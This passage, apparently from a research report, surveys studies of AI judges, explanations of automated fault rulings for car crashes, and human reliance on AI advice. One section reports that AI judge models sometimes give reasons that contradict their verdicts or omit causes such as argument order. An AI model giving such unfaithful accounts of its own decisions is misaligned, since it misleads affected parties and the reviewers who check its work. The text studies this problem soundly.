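Persuasion improves a decision when an advocate raises a legal point the judge would have missed, but not when the advocate wins through style. To separate the two effects, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one side having seen the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed side won more often in all eight contests, but usually by a small margin, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Legal content therefore seems to affect who wins, but it probably does not explain most of the gap between advocates.

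Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The AI judges were evidently responding to something that the graduates did not value. The number of arguments may be part of it, since all four configurations of the Chinese model Qwen favoured the side that made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

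Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in these experiments. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra, Google from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4, and Anthropic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models were generally harder to sway with a one-sided argument, so the newest may well be harder still, but the percentages were measured on the older models.

### Whether the written reasons produced the result

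Posner listed unreliable explanations among the main obstacles to replacing human judges with AI. He said AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

Part of the problem may be the texts the models are trained on. Judges do not always give their real reasons in their opinions, and textbooks describe an idealised system in which judges simply follow the law. A model trained on these texts can learn to write a convincing judgment without learning why the judge reached it. Best and Donohue's reading of jury verdicts suggests that people have the same problem.

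A verdict that contradicts its explanation is the clearest sign that the explanation is unfaithful. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a judge model occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner. They did not count how often this happened because it would have meant rereading about 24,000 decisions. The equivalent in a fault dispute would be a report that blames driver A for turning without a safe gap and then assigns most of the fault to driver B. Software that extracted only the percentage would miss the contradiction, which a claims handler would catch by reading the whole report.

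Most unfaithful explanations would be harder to spot, because the reasons and the result would agree. One way to look for them is to change something the explanation leaves out, such as the order of the arguments, and see whether the result changes. If a judgment cites only facts and law, but the other party would have won had its argument come first, the judgment has left out part of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18% of its decisions when the order was swapped, which is too many to put down to chance, so the order must have affected some of them, though someone reading a single judgment couldn't tell whether it was one of these.

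GPT-5 did well by the same test on the choice-of-law case. Posner and Saran varied the court, the place of the accident and the sympathetic party, and the legal tests correctly predicted its answer in all eight versions. An explanation such as "Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident" would have been a reliable guide to how it behaved. These results are much better evidence of what happened inside the model than a well-written opinion, though they are not proof. They also suggest that explanations are easier to check when a system applies a fixed rule, as it would with a fault chart, than when it weighs many circumstances.

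### What feature weights can reveal about a wrong split

Another approach is to calculate how much each fact affected the system's output, ignoring what the system writes. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. Here the members are the facts of the case, and the amount to divide is the change in the system's output.

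In the invented left-turn crash, suppose the system gives B the following shares of the fault when it receives different facts:

- No facts about either driver: 50%
- A's turn alone: 20%
- B's speeding alone: 65%
- Both facts: 30%

Together, the two facts lower B's share by 20 points, from 50% to 30%. The part of this drop due to each fact depends on which one the system receives first, so the Shapley method averages each fact's effect over both orders.

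| Order | Effect of A's turn | Effect of B's speeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn first | 50 to 20 = −30 | 20 to 30 = +10 |
| Speeding first | 65 to 30 = −35 | 50 to 65 = +15 |
| Average | −32.5 | +12.5 |

A's turn therefore contributes −32.5 points to B's share and B's speeding contributes +12.5, which add up to −20. For any number of facts, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

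Here φᵢ is the contribution of fact i, n is the number of facts, and v(S) is the system's output when it receives only the facts in S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out fact i. The final bracket is the change in output when the system also receives fact i. The factorials give the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before fact i. With two facts, each order counts for half, as in the table.

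These numbers can reveal that a decision relied on a factor it should have ignored. They also come from the system's behaviour, which avoids the risk of a language model inventing a plausible explanation afterwards.

However, the contributions explain the output but don't show whether 30% is legally right. If a faulty system gave B 20 points more fault in every situation (70%, 40%, 85% and 50%), the contributions would still be −32.5 and +12.5, but B would bear half the fault and recover 5,000 instead of 7,000. Only a comparison with the chart or with past cases would reveal the mistake.

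A false fact is just as hard to detect. If the speed figure were wrong, the contribution of "B's speeding" would still be +12.5, because it measures how the system used the figure it received.

B could also misread the number as meaning that disproving the speeding would lower his share by 12.5 points and bring him another 1,250. His share would actually fall from 30% to 20%, which is worth 1,000. A counterfactual explanation would have shown him this directly.

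The contributions also depend on how the system treats a fact that is left out. The example assumes that, without the speeding, the system treats B as having kept to the limit. If it treated his speed as unknown instead, it might give him 25% for A's turn alone. With the other three figures unchanged, the contributions would become −30 and +10, and B would receive a different explanation of the same decision.

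The method gets harder to apply as cases become more realistic. Ten facts can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, so software often estimates the values from a sample of them. A system such as TrafficRAG starts from video, which does not come divided into facts, so someone has to decide what counts as a single fact before any calculation can begin. Removing one detail from the description could also change which laws and past cases the system retrieves. The method assigns no contribution to facts that never reached the system.

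## Experiments with people who are judged or who look on

Even if driver B receives an accurate account of how software arrived at his 30% share of the fault, he still has to decide whether to accept it. Researchers study that choice mostly with vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and rate. One experiment deals with fault for car accidents. The others deal with court rulings, bail, public administration, insurance prices and credit, so applying their results to drivers involves some guesswork.

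### An AI judge for car accidents

*The effect of anthropomorphism and attribution plausibility on human trust* (Tsai, 2023), a master's thesis from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, is the direct test of trust in automated judgements of car-accident fault. Tsai told participants in an online experiment that researchers were training an "AI Judge" to allocate responsibility for accidents. Participants reviewed its decisions and the explanation for each, then rated its performance and their trust in it. Tsai varied whether the explanations were plausible and whether the AI judge looked like a human or a machine.

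The thesis is about attribution, the psychologists' term for working out why somebody acted as they did. Dividing fault depends heavily on it. A driver who turned left too early may have misjudged the gap, failed to see the oncoming car or knowingly risked crossing in front of it, and most people would not blame the driver equally in all three cases.

Trust fell when the AI judge gave implausible explanations. It fell further and faster when the judge looked human, apparently because a human appearance raised expectations that the explanations did not meet. An insurer that gives a friendly face to software that assigns fault may therefore lose more trust when the explanations are poor.

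Tsai compared plausible explanations with implausible ones but did not include a group that received no explanation. The experiment can therefore show that implausible explanations lead to less trust than plausible ones, but not that plausible explanations raise trust compared with no explanation. The participants were reviewers helping to improve a system and had no money at stake, so they were closer to onlookers than to drivers.

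A plausible explanation can also be wrong. If the poor explanations came from poor reasoning, participants were right to lose trust. But TrafficRAG could misread a video and still produce a plausible report, and Tsai's result doesn't suggest that readers would trust that report less than a correct one.

### Losing in court with and without an explanation

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some participants read a process explanation of how the AI worked, others read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation.

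| Average rating on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

These are large changes for a short piece of text. However, on the scale from 1 to 7, cognitive trust rose only to slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4, and affective trust stayed below it. On average, participants who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

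An outcome explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and a process explanation lowered it by 0.80, or 86% as much. But a process explanation is the same for every losing party, so it can't have helped participants judge whether their own ruling was right. Most of the fall in intended appeals probably had some other cause.

The researchers' own answer is procedural justice, and above all respect. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Figures like this usually come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between:

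Share through respect = (a × b) / c

Here a is how much an explanation raises the feeling of respect, b is how much trust rises with each extra point of respect, and c is the explanation's total effect on trust. For example, if an explanation raised respect by 1.2 points and cognitive trust rose by 0.75 points with each extra point of respect (both values are invented), respect would account for 0.9 points of the 1.40-point rise in trust, or 64%.

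The least reliable estimate is b, because researchers can randomly assign who gets an explanation but not who feels respected. Some participants may have trusted the process for another reason and then described it as respectful. The percentages are therefore suggestive, and the true share could be much lower.

If respect does matter this much, institutions can raise trust with fairly little effort. Aioi Nissay Dowa, for example, has an employee phone customers before sending them the video about their fault ratio, and the call may raise trust as much as the 3D reconstruction does. But an insurer can be just as respectful when the ratio is wrong. Marius Claudy of UCD says explanations help people feel that the court takes their concerns seriously. That feeling doesn't show that the court has done so, and the press release mentions no comparison between sound and mistaken rulings.

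### Fewer appeals against wrong decisions

Courts and insurers have reason to welcome fewer appeals, since each one takes time and money. But appeals are also one of the main ways to correct mistakes, so it matters a great deal which ones people stop filing.

An insurer that only counts disputes cannot tell whether an explanation helps drivers recognise wrong fault ratios or merely reassures them. Suppose an insurer proposes 1,000 ratios, of which 100 are wrong, and 30% of drivers dispute theirs whether or not it is right. That makes 270 disputes over correct ratios and 30 over wrong ones. The insurer then adds an explanation, and disputes fall to 200. If the explanation helped drivers recognise wrong ratios, 140 of those disputes might be over correct ratios and 60 over wrong ones. If it reassured all drivers equally, the split would be 180 and 20. Assuming every justified dispute succeeds,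 the number of wrong ratios left standing would fall from 70 to 40 in the first case and rise to 80 in the second.

No one seems to have run this test on court rulings or fault ratios, but there is a good one on credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) had 8,860 UK adults judge five invented credit applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, learned that the lender had used an algorithm that could make errors, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They earned money for correct answers.

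Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrong rejections, each with a different fault:

- The algorithm used false data. Its record showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- It relied too much on one factor. It considered only debt collection accounts and ignored, among other things, an income of £180,000.
- It left out relevant factors, including an income of £280,000.

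The comparison group received a list of the data available to the algorithm, with their source and the averages for past applicants, but was not told how the algorithm used them. Other groups learned which factors the algorithm had considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. One of these groups also saw the exact rule that produced the decision. The table shows the share of participants who rightly challenged each wrong rejection, and the share who felt confident they could challenge an incorrect decision.

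| | List of data | Data and factors used | Data, factors and exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenged: false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged: relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged: left out relevant factors | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 76% | 76% |

More information about the algorithm's logic made people more confident and worse at noticing when the logic was bad. It reduced justified challenges to the lender's decisions. It did not reduce pointless complaints, because more than 90% of participants in every group already accepted the correct rejection.

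Belton and colleagues suspect that participants who saw the rule began checking whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis, but it fits the results well, because adding the rule did the most harm where the algorithm had correctly applied a bad one.

A driver could easily fall into the same habit. Suppose B reads that the chart sets fault at 80:20 for a left turn across an oncoming car and shifts it ten points for speeding. He can check that this gives 70:30, but he is less likely to ask whether the software chose the right chart entry or missed that A was driving without lights.

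The row on false data is more encouraging, because nearly everyone noticed an error they could check. But the check was unusually easy, since participants could compare the applicant's true profile with the data the algorithm had used. B may have only his memory of how fast he was going to compare with the algorithm's data.

This experiment compared explanations with a list of data, whereas the Dublin one compared them with no explanation. It therefore doesn't show whether giving no explanation would have led to more or fewer justified challenges. Which challenges counted as justified also depended on a simplified model of which applicants would miss a payment. The experiment is still the best evidence in this group on whether people challenge the decisions they should, and it gives courts a good reason not to treat a fall in appeals as a success in itself.

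### General rules and reasons about one's own case

If an insurer is going to explain a ratio, it has to choose how specific to be. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared several levels of detail with 4,250 participants, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. The cases were administrative decisions, not court rulings. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applied for a master's programme. Participants learned that either a person or an automated system had decided, and received one of five kinds of reasons. Applied to B's crash, with invented wording, these would be:

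- No reasons: "B bears 30% of the fault."
- A placebo: "B bears 30% of the fault in accordance with the applicable regulations."
- An abstract rule: "Fault depends on who had to give way and on each driver's speed."
- A causal explanation: "B bears 30% because he was speeding when A turned across his path."
- A counterfactual explanation: "If B had kept to the speed limit, he would have borne 20%."

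In the experiment, the causal and counterfactual versions also included the abstract rule, so participants who received them got both more information and more specific information.

Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones overall. They rated both kinds as fairer when given reasons about the individual case than when given more abstract reasons or none. Case-specific reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap between the two and in some cases nearly closed it. An insurer that only quotes the chart entry is therefore likely to seem less fair than one that also explains how the entry applies to the crash.

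This seems at odds with the Dublin result, in which a general account of the AI reduced intended appeals almost as much as a specific one. The results may differ because participants rated different things, since a person can think a procedure is unfair and still not want to appeal. Also, Henning and Langenbach's general text described the criteria for a decision, whereas the Dublin text described an unfamiliar technology, and people who have just lost a case involving AI may want reassurance about the technology first. The German study is the better guide to perceived fairness because it separated general from specific reasons more finely and had about five times as many participants.

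Specific reasons also give B something to contest, an advantage that fairness ratings don't capture. He can learn from either the causal or the counterfactual explanation, but not from the placebo, that the decision depended on his speed.

Henning and Langenbach cite an earlier study by Warren and colleagues about legal driving limits, in which counterfactual explanations received higher trust scores than causal ones. Counterfactuals are attractive partly because they can tell people what to do differently next time, such as asking for a smaller loan. B cannot go back and drive more slowly, but he can use a counterfactual to learn how much he would gain by disproving the speed figure.

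### When the style of explanation makes a difference

An older set of experiments also covered car insurance, but the decision was about price, not fault. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) described an insurer that set premiums using a sensor in the car. One invented customer, Sarah, had been driving for 17 years, had been in one accident that was not her fault, and broke the speed limit about once every two months. The insurer used a computer to decide, and she did not get the cheapest premium. Other cases concerned loans, promotions, frozen bank accounts and overbooked flights, and the decision always went against the customer or employee.

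The researchers wrote four styles of explanation. One listed how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person. A "sensitivity" explanation, a kind of counterfactual, showed how much a factor would have to change to alter the result. A demographic explanation gave statistics about similar groups of people. A case-based explanation described one similar person. For example, Sarah read about Claire, a customer who drove much as Sarah did and had an accident the following year.

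In one experiment, 325 people each saw a series of cases with either a single style of explanation or none, and the style made almost no difference to how fair they found the decisions. In another, 65 different people saw several lenders or insurers turn down the same customer, each giving a different style of explanation, and the style made a clear difference. Participants thought the process less fair when the explanation was case-based, especially compared with the sensitivity style.

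The reported tests compare the four styles with one another, not with giving no explanation, so this result isn't evidence that explanations don't work. The Dublin researchers did test whether an explanation is better than none. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case. A driver with one crash and one insurer is in much the same position as the larger group, but without the repetition. If both drivers' insurers send B an explanation, though, he can compare them, and a weak one may then count against the company that sent it.

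The poor results for case-based explanations may not carry over to decisions about fault. The explanation used Claire's accident to predict what Sarah might do, and several participants objected to judging one person by another's behaviour. In a fault dispute, a past case shows how a court treated similar conduct, and lawyers already argue this way. Drivers therefore have less reason to resent the comparison, though they still may.

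Understanding a decision is also different from accepting it. Across the cases, ratings of whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome were closely correlated, at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between understanding the process and thinking the outcome deserved was only 0.36. A driver can follow every step from the chart to the 30% and still think the 30% is wrong because he disagrees with the chart, as did the students who gave lower shares than the Japanese chart.

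Experiments on bail suggest that the style of an explanation matters somewhat more. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed onlookers six defendants each and asked them to predict whether each would reoffend. The participants then saw the prediction of software meant to help a judge decide on bail, with one of four styles of explanation, and rated how fairly the software had made it. According to Belton and colleagues, the type of explanation influenced the fairness ratings of the 160 participants. Making their own prediction first probably led participants to read the explanation more critically, because they had something to compare it with. Claims handlers could also judge a case themselves before opening the software's proposal, but few drivers could.

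More detail can also make an explanation worse. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment on government policy in which very detailed information about an AI system's inner workings sometimes confused the public. A list of everything TrafficRAG searches would be of little use to B, but the two or three provisions and cases that shaped his ratio might help him.

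### A hearing before a robot judge

B may care more about giving his side of the story than about receiving reasons. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested the value of both with US participants.

The researchers invented cases about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision and a criminal sentencing. They varied whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, that is, whether people could understand how the judge had reached it.

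Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and making AI decisions more interpretable also narrowed the gap. An AI judge that offers a hearing or a more interpretable decision can seem as fair as a human judge who offers neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

That comparison favours the AI, since a human judge could also hold a hearing and write clearly. Offsetting may therefore achieve little in court, where hearings are normal. It is more relevant to insurance, where the usual alternative to the software is a claims handler with a large pile of files, and B may never get to put his case to anyone in person.

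Chen and colleagues discuss a deeper objection from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that the essence of adjudication is that the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On this view, if a machine can't respond to reasons, a hearing before it is an empty ritual, however fair it seems to participants. Experiments by Suttle and Lillis give mixed evidence on whether machines can respond to reasons, since AI judges responded to legal content but also to arguments that merely matched their preferences.

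In an exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness did more to explain why people preferred human judges than beliefs about whether the judge understood the litigant or gave them a voice. This does not contradict the Dublin finding about respect, because the two analyses address different questions. Respect may explain why an explanation improves people's view of an AI-assisted ruling, while doubts about accuracy may explain why they would still rather have a human judge.

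If that is right, accuracy figures could do more to close the gap than a warmer tone. They would also give B a good reason to trust the software if it has a strong record in left-turn cases.

### The kind of case

Henning and Langenbach list studies in which participants favoured automated decisions over purely human ones, including one on traffic control. Traffic control is closer to allocating fault than sentencing is, though enforcing a traffic rule usually takes less judgement than dividing blame between two drivers.

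Trust in an algorithmic judge also seems to depend on how emotional the dispute is. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin and colleagues asked 608 Americans to imagine divorcing and taking the case to either a human or an algorithmic judge. The divorce was simple, technically complicated (with a mortgage and an inheritance, for example) or emotionally complicated. Participants trusted the human judge more, and trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complicated cases. By analogy, drivers might accept software more readily for a dented bumper than for a crash that injured a child, even if the same chart entry applied to both.

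Discussion can bring out preferences that a rating scale misses. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public discussed whether they would give up some accuracy for a system that could explain its decisions. In healthcare and recruitment, jurors considered the more accurate system fairer. In criminal justice, they preferred the explainable one, doubted that AI should decide without human involvement, and thought explanations could help start a conversation about the decision.

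Fault allocation shares features with both groups. It is routine, like sorting job applications, but it also tells a person that they did wrong. The juries give no direct answer for car accidents, so insurers should not assume that customers will want the most accurate system even if it cannot give reasons.

### Imagined losses and real disputes

In the Dublin experiment, people who received no explanation rated their intention to appeal at 5.26 out of 7, but they did not have to find a lawyer, pay a fee or wait for a hearing. Hardly any of the Japanese injury accidents that Tanase studied reached court. The comparison is loose, because most of those drivers had settled and had no ruling to appeal, but it is a reminder that pursuing a real dispute takes much more money and effort than answering a questionnaire. An explanation that lowers the rating by 0.93 points might therefore prevent many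 real appeals or hardly any.

Real losses could also change how people read an explanation. Someone who stands to lose 3,000 has a reason to look for mistakes, and someone who is hurt or angry may reject even a good explanation. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no consequences and could not ask for a human review or appeal. Payments in the credit experiment gave people a reason to be accurate, but being paid for a right answer is different from having one's own loan refused.

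Another problem is that people may ignore explanations. While preparing their experiments, Binns and colleagues found that people generally paid little attention to the explanations until these appeared in dialog boxes. An insurer's explanation may arrive as one of several email attachments, and if most customers never open it, laboratory results probably overstate its effect. A phone call followed by a short video may hold their attention better.

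The explanations were also mostly artificial. Henning and Langenbach used simplified texts that could apply equally to a human or an automated decision. Binns and colleagues did not take their explanations from a working model, and they deliberately set aside whether an explanation described the model's actual logic. Because participants rated well-written reasons that no system had produced, their answers cannot show whether drivers would notice when a real system's reasons did not reflect its actual logic.

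## Experiments with people who decide with AI advice

A claims handler can overrule a fault ratio proposed by an AI, but most drivers can only ask someone else to change it. Researchers can count how often people in the handler's position follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. No published experiment seems to have given claims handlers AI advice on dividing fault. The closest experiments asked people to judge guilt, choose a sentence, predict reoffending, check debt claims or answer questions from a law-school admission test.

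### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Agreement is a poor measure of reliance, because a handler who signs off a 70:30 split may have reached 70:30 alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by asking people to decide twice, once before they see the AI's advice and once after. They then look only at the cases in which the first decision and the advice differed, and calculate two rates:

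Correct switching = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Holding firm = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call the rate of switching to correct advice relative AI reliance, and the rate of holding firm against wrong advice relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A person has to tell good advice from bad to score high on both.

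Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the methods, lists three main approaches, which use different terms. For example, when a person starts out wrong and adopts the AI's right answer, the term is "correct AI reliance" in one approach and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes simpler measures that many experiments use. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it.

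The weight of advice suits fault ratios because a handler can move part of the way toward the software's figure. Suppose a handler first gives driver B 20% of the fault, sees that the software proposes 40%, and settles on 30%. The handler has moved half the distance, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It does not measure whether the handler should have moved at all. If 20% was right, the compromise costs B 1,000 on a loss of 10,000.

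Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a weak substitute for observing how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two measures in a fact-checking experiment, so participants' answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. Reported reliance was higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

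### One hundred crash files

An invented example shows why both rates matter. A reviewer decides who was mainly at fault in 100 crash files, then sees the AI's answer and decides again. The AI gives only its answer in one version and adds an explanation in the other.

| Who is right at first | Files | Right in the end, no explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
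| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Only the reviewer | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 78 |

Without explanations, the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 20 files where only the AI is right, and in 3 of the 10 where only the reviewer is right. With explanations, those numbers rise to 16 and 8. Reliance nearly doubles, from 13 switches to 24, but accuracy increases by only one point. The rate of correct switching goes from 50% to 80%, while the rate at which the reviewer keeps a correct answer when the AI is wrong falls from 70% to 20%.

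With explanations, the reviewer catches two of the software's mistakes instead of seven, although the insurer employs the reviewer partly to catch them. An insurer that tracked only how often its staff accepted the software's answer would miss this and think the explanations were a great success. The AI alone would have been right in 80 files, so the insurer would have done better without the reviewer in both versions. A reviewer who could always tell which answer was right would have been right in 90.

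The result also depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree:

Files right in the end = 60 + 20 × correct switching + 10 × holding firm

If the reviewer were more accurate than the AI, with 20 files that only the reviewer got right and 10 that only the AI got right, the same two rates would give 79 right answers without explanations and 72 with them. An explanation that persuades people equally well whether it is right or wrong therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and does harm when it is less accurate. To find out which is more accurate, an insurer would need someone independent to check a sample of the files on which its staff and software disagreed.

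Real explanations have produced this trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to switch correctly more often than explanations that listed important features did, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. But people who saw examples held firm less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. These wide ranges leave the size of both effects uncertain, but their direction matters for systems such as TrafficRAG, which supports its reports with similar past cases.

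Explanations may help people accept correct AI advice without making them much more likely to accept wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted in the review. With highlighting, the share of wrong initial answers that participants corrected when the AI was right rose from about 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance. The share of correct initial answers they kept when the AI was wrong barely changed (72% without highlighting and 69% with it). Overall, the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 2.5 points with highlighting and lowered it by 1.6 points without.

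These participants were initially only about 55% accurate, when guessing would give 50%, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. The highlighting changed what people did, but their average reported trust in the AI was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

### Predicting reoffending and choosing jail terms

Early experiments on legal decisions used statistical models that produced a prediction or a number. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations from such a model made people more accurate. Of 300 people recruited online, half predicted whether real US defendants had reoffended within two years, and half predicted whether people in census records had high incomes. Participants each judged 50 people and learned after each judgement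 whether they were right.

Some participants decided without AI, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the prediction. In a car-accident case, such a rule might be "A turned left across oncoming traffic, and B had a green light", if changing any other fact would almost never change the AI's prediction.

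When predicting reoffending, participants without AI were right about 64% of the time. The AI was right about 69% of the time, but neither its predictions nor the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. When predicting income, participants were more accurate with the AI's predictions, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of its mistakes. Explanations did not improve that sense or make people follow the AI more.

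In the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations clearly did better than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that, without a group that saw predictions alone, researchers could easily have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

A later sentencing experiment, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), had a more encouraging result. Participants estimated the jail term in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The researchers varied whether the AI was highly accurate and whether its explanations were human-like. Participants trusted the accurate AI more, and their stated trust in it grew over the course of the cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised trust in the accurate AI.

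That is roughly how an explanation should work if trust is to depend on quality. It also fits Tsai's finding that a human appearance made people less forgiving of an AI judge with implausible explanations. But the sentencing experiment compared human-like explanations with other explanations, so it cannot show what an explanation adds to a number alone. Its participants also had 20 cases to form a view of the AI, which is experience a claims handler has with the software but a driver in a first crash lacks.

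### Reasons that a reader can check

Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which people may find easier to use than a list of features or a rule. The most striking evidence for these explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Participants saw an AI's answer alone or with one of three additions.

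| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both follow the AI's right answers and avoid its wrong ones. The figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5). People who saw only its answers scored lower than they would have by always copying them, while people who also read the explanations scored about 12 percentage points higher than the AI.

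The type of question probably explains much of this success. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can test each step of an argument and notice where it fails. A reader of a crash report can't check B's speed this way.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, found a much smaller effect when it tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data, such as images and text. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by type of data. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. People corrected the AI less often when its advice was broken down. This gives an insurer reason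 to test whether showing staff separate findings from the video and the police report makes them more critical before adopting the practice.

Showing how confident the AI is has also had mixed results. The LSAT participants who saw a probability became more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, and were no more accurate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an older experiment on predicting incomes, in which people adjusted their trust when they saw a message such as "correct 8 times out of 10" for similar cases. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on that adjustment. Adjusting trust well was not enough to improve the final decisions, which also depend on whether people know something that the AI doesn't. A handler who learns that the software is unsure about a left-turn crash still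 needs other evidence to decide it.

### Checking debt cases with quotations

The experiment closest to a claims handler's paperwork comes from debt collection. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with judges and staff lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never responded. The court must still check that the claimant's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements, and the staff lawyers have about four minutes per case.

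Human review under that pressure is not very reliable. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

The Default Assistant software uses the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and picks out quotations or tables. A separate step checks that those passages appear in the court file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") and a short explanation linked to the remaining passages. The reviewer can click through to the original page.

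This kind of explanation gives the reviewer the evidence for an answer rather than an account of how the model reasoned. The reviewer can judge that evidence even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can increase over-reliance, while explanations that help people verify an answer can reduce it.

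In a test of the assistant, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about 26% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest where the answer was hard to find in long documents. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the claimant had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, but only from 90% to 91% on whether the request for judgment matched the original complaint, which is a narrower comparison.

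Students with the AI assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the 100-file example, by contrast, the reviewer made the AI's results worse.

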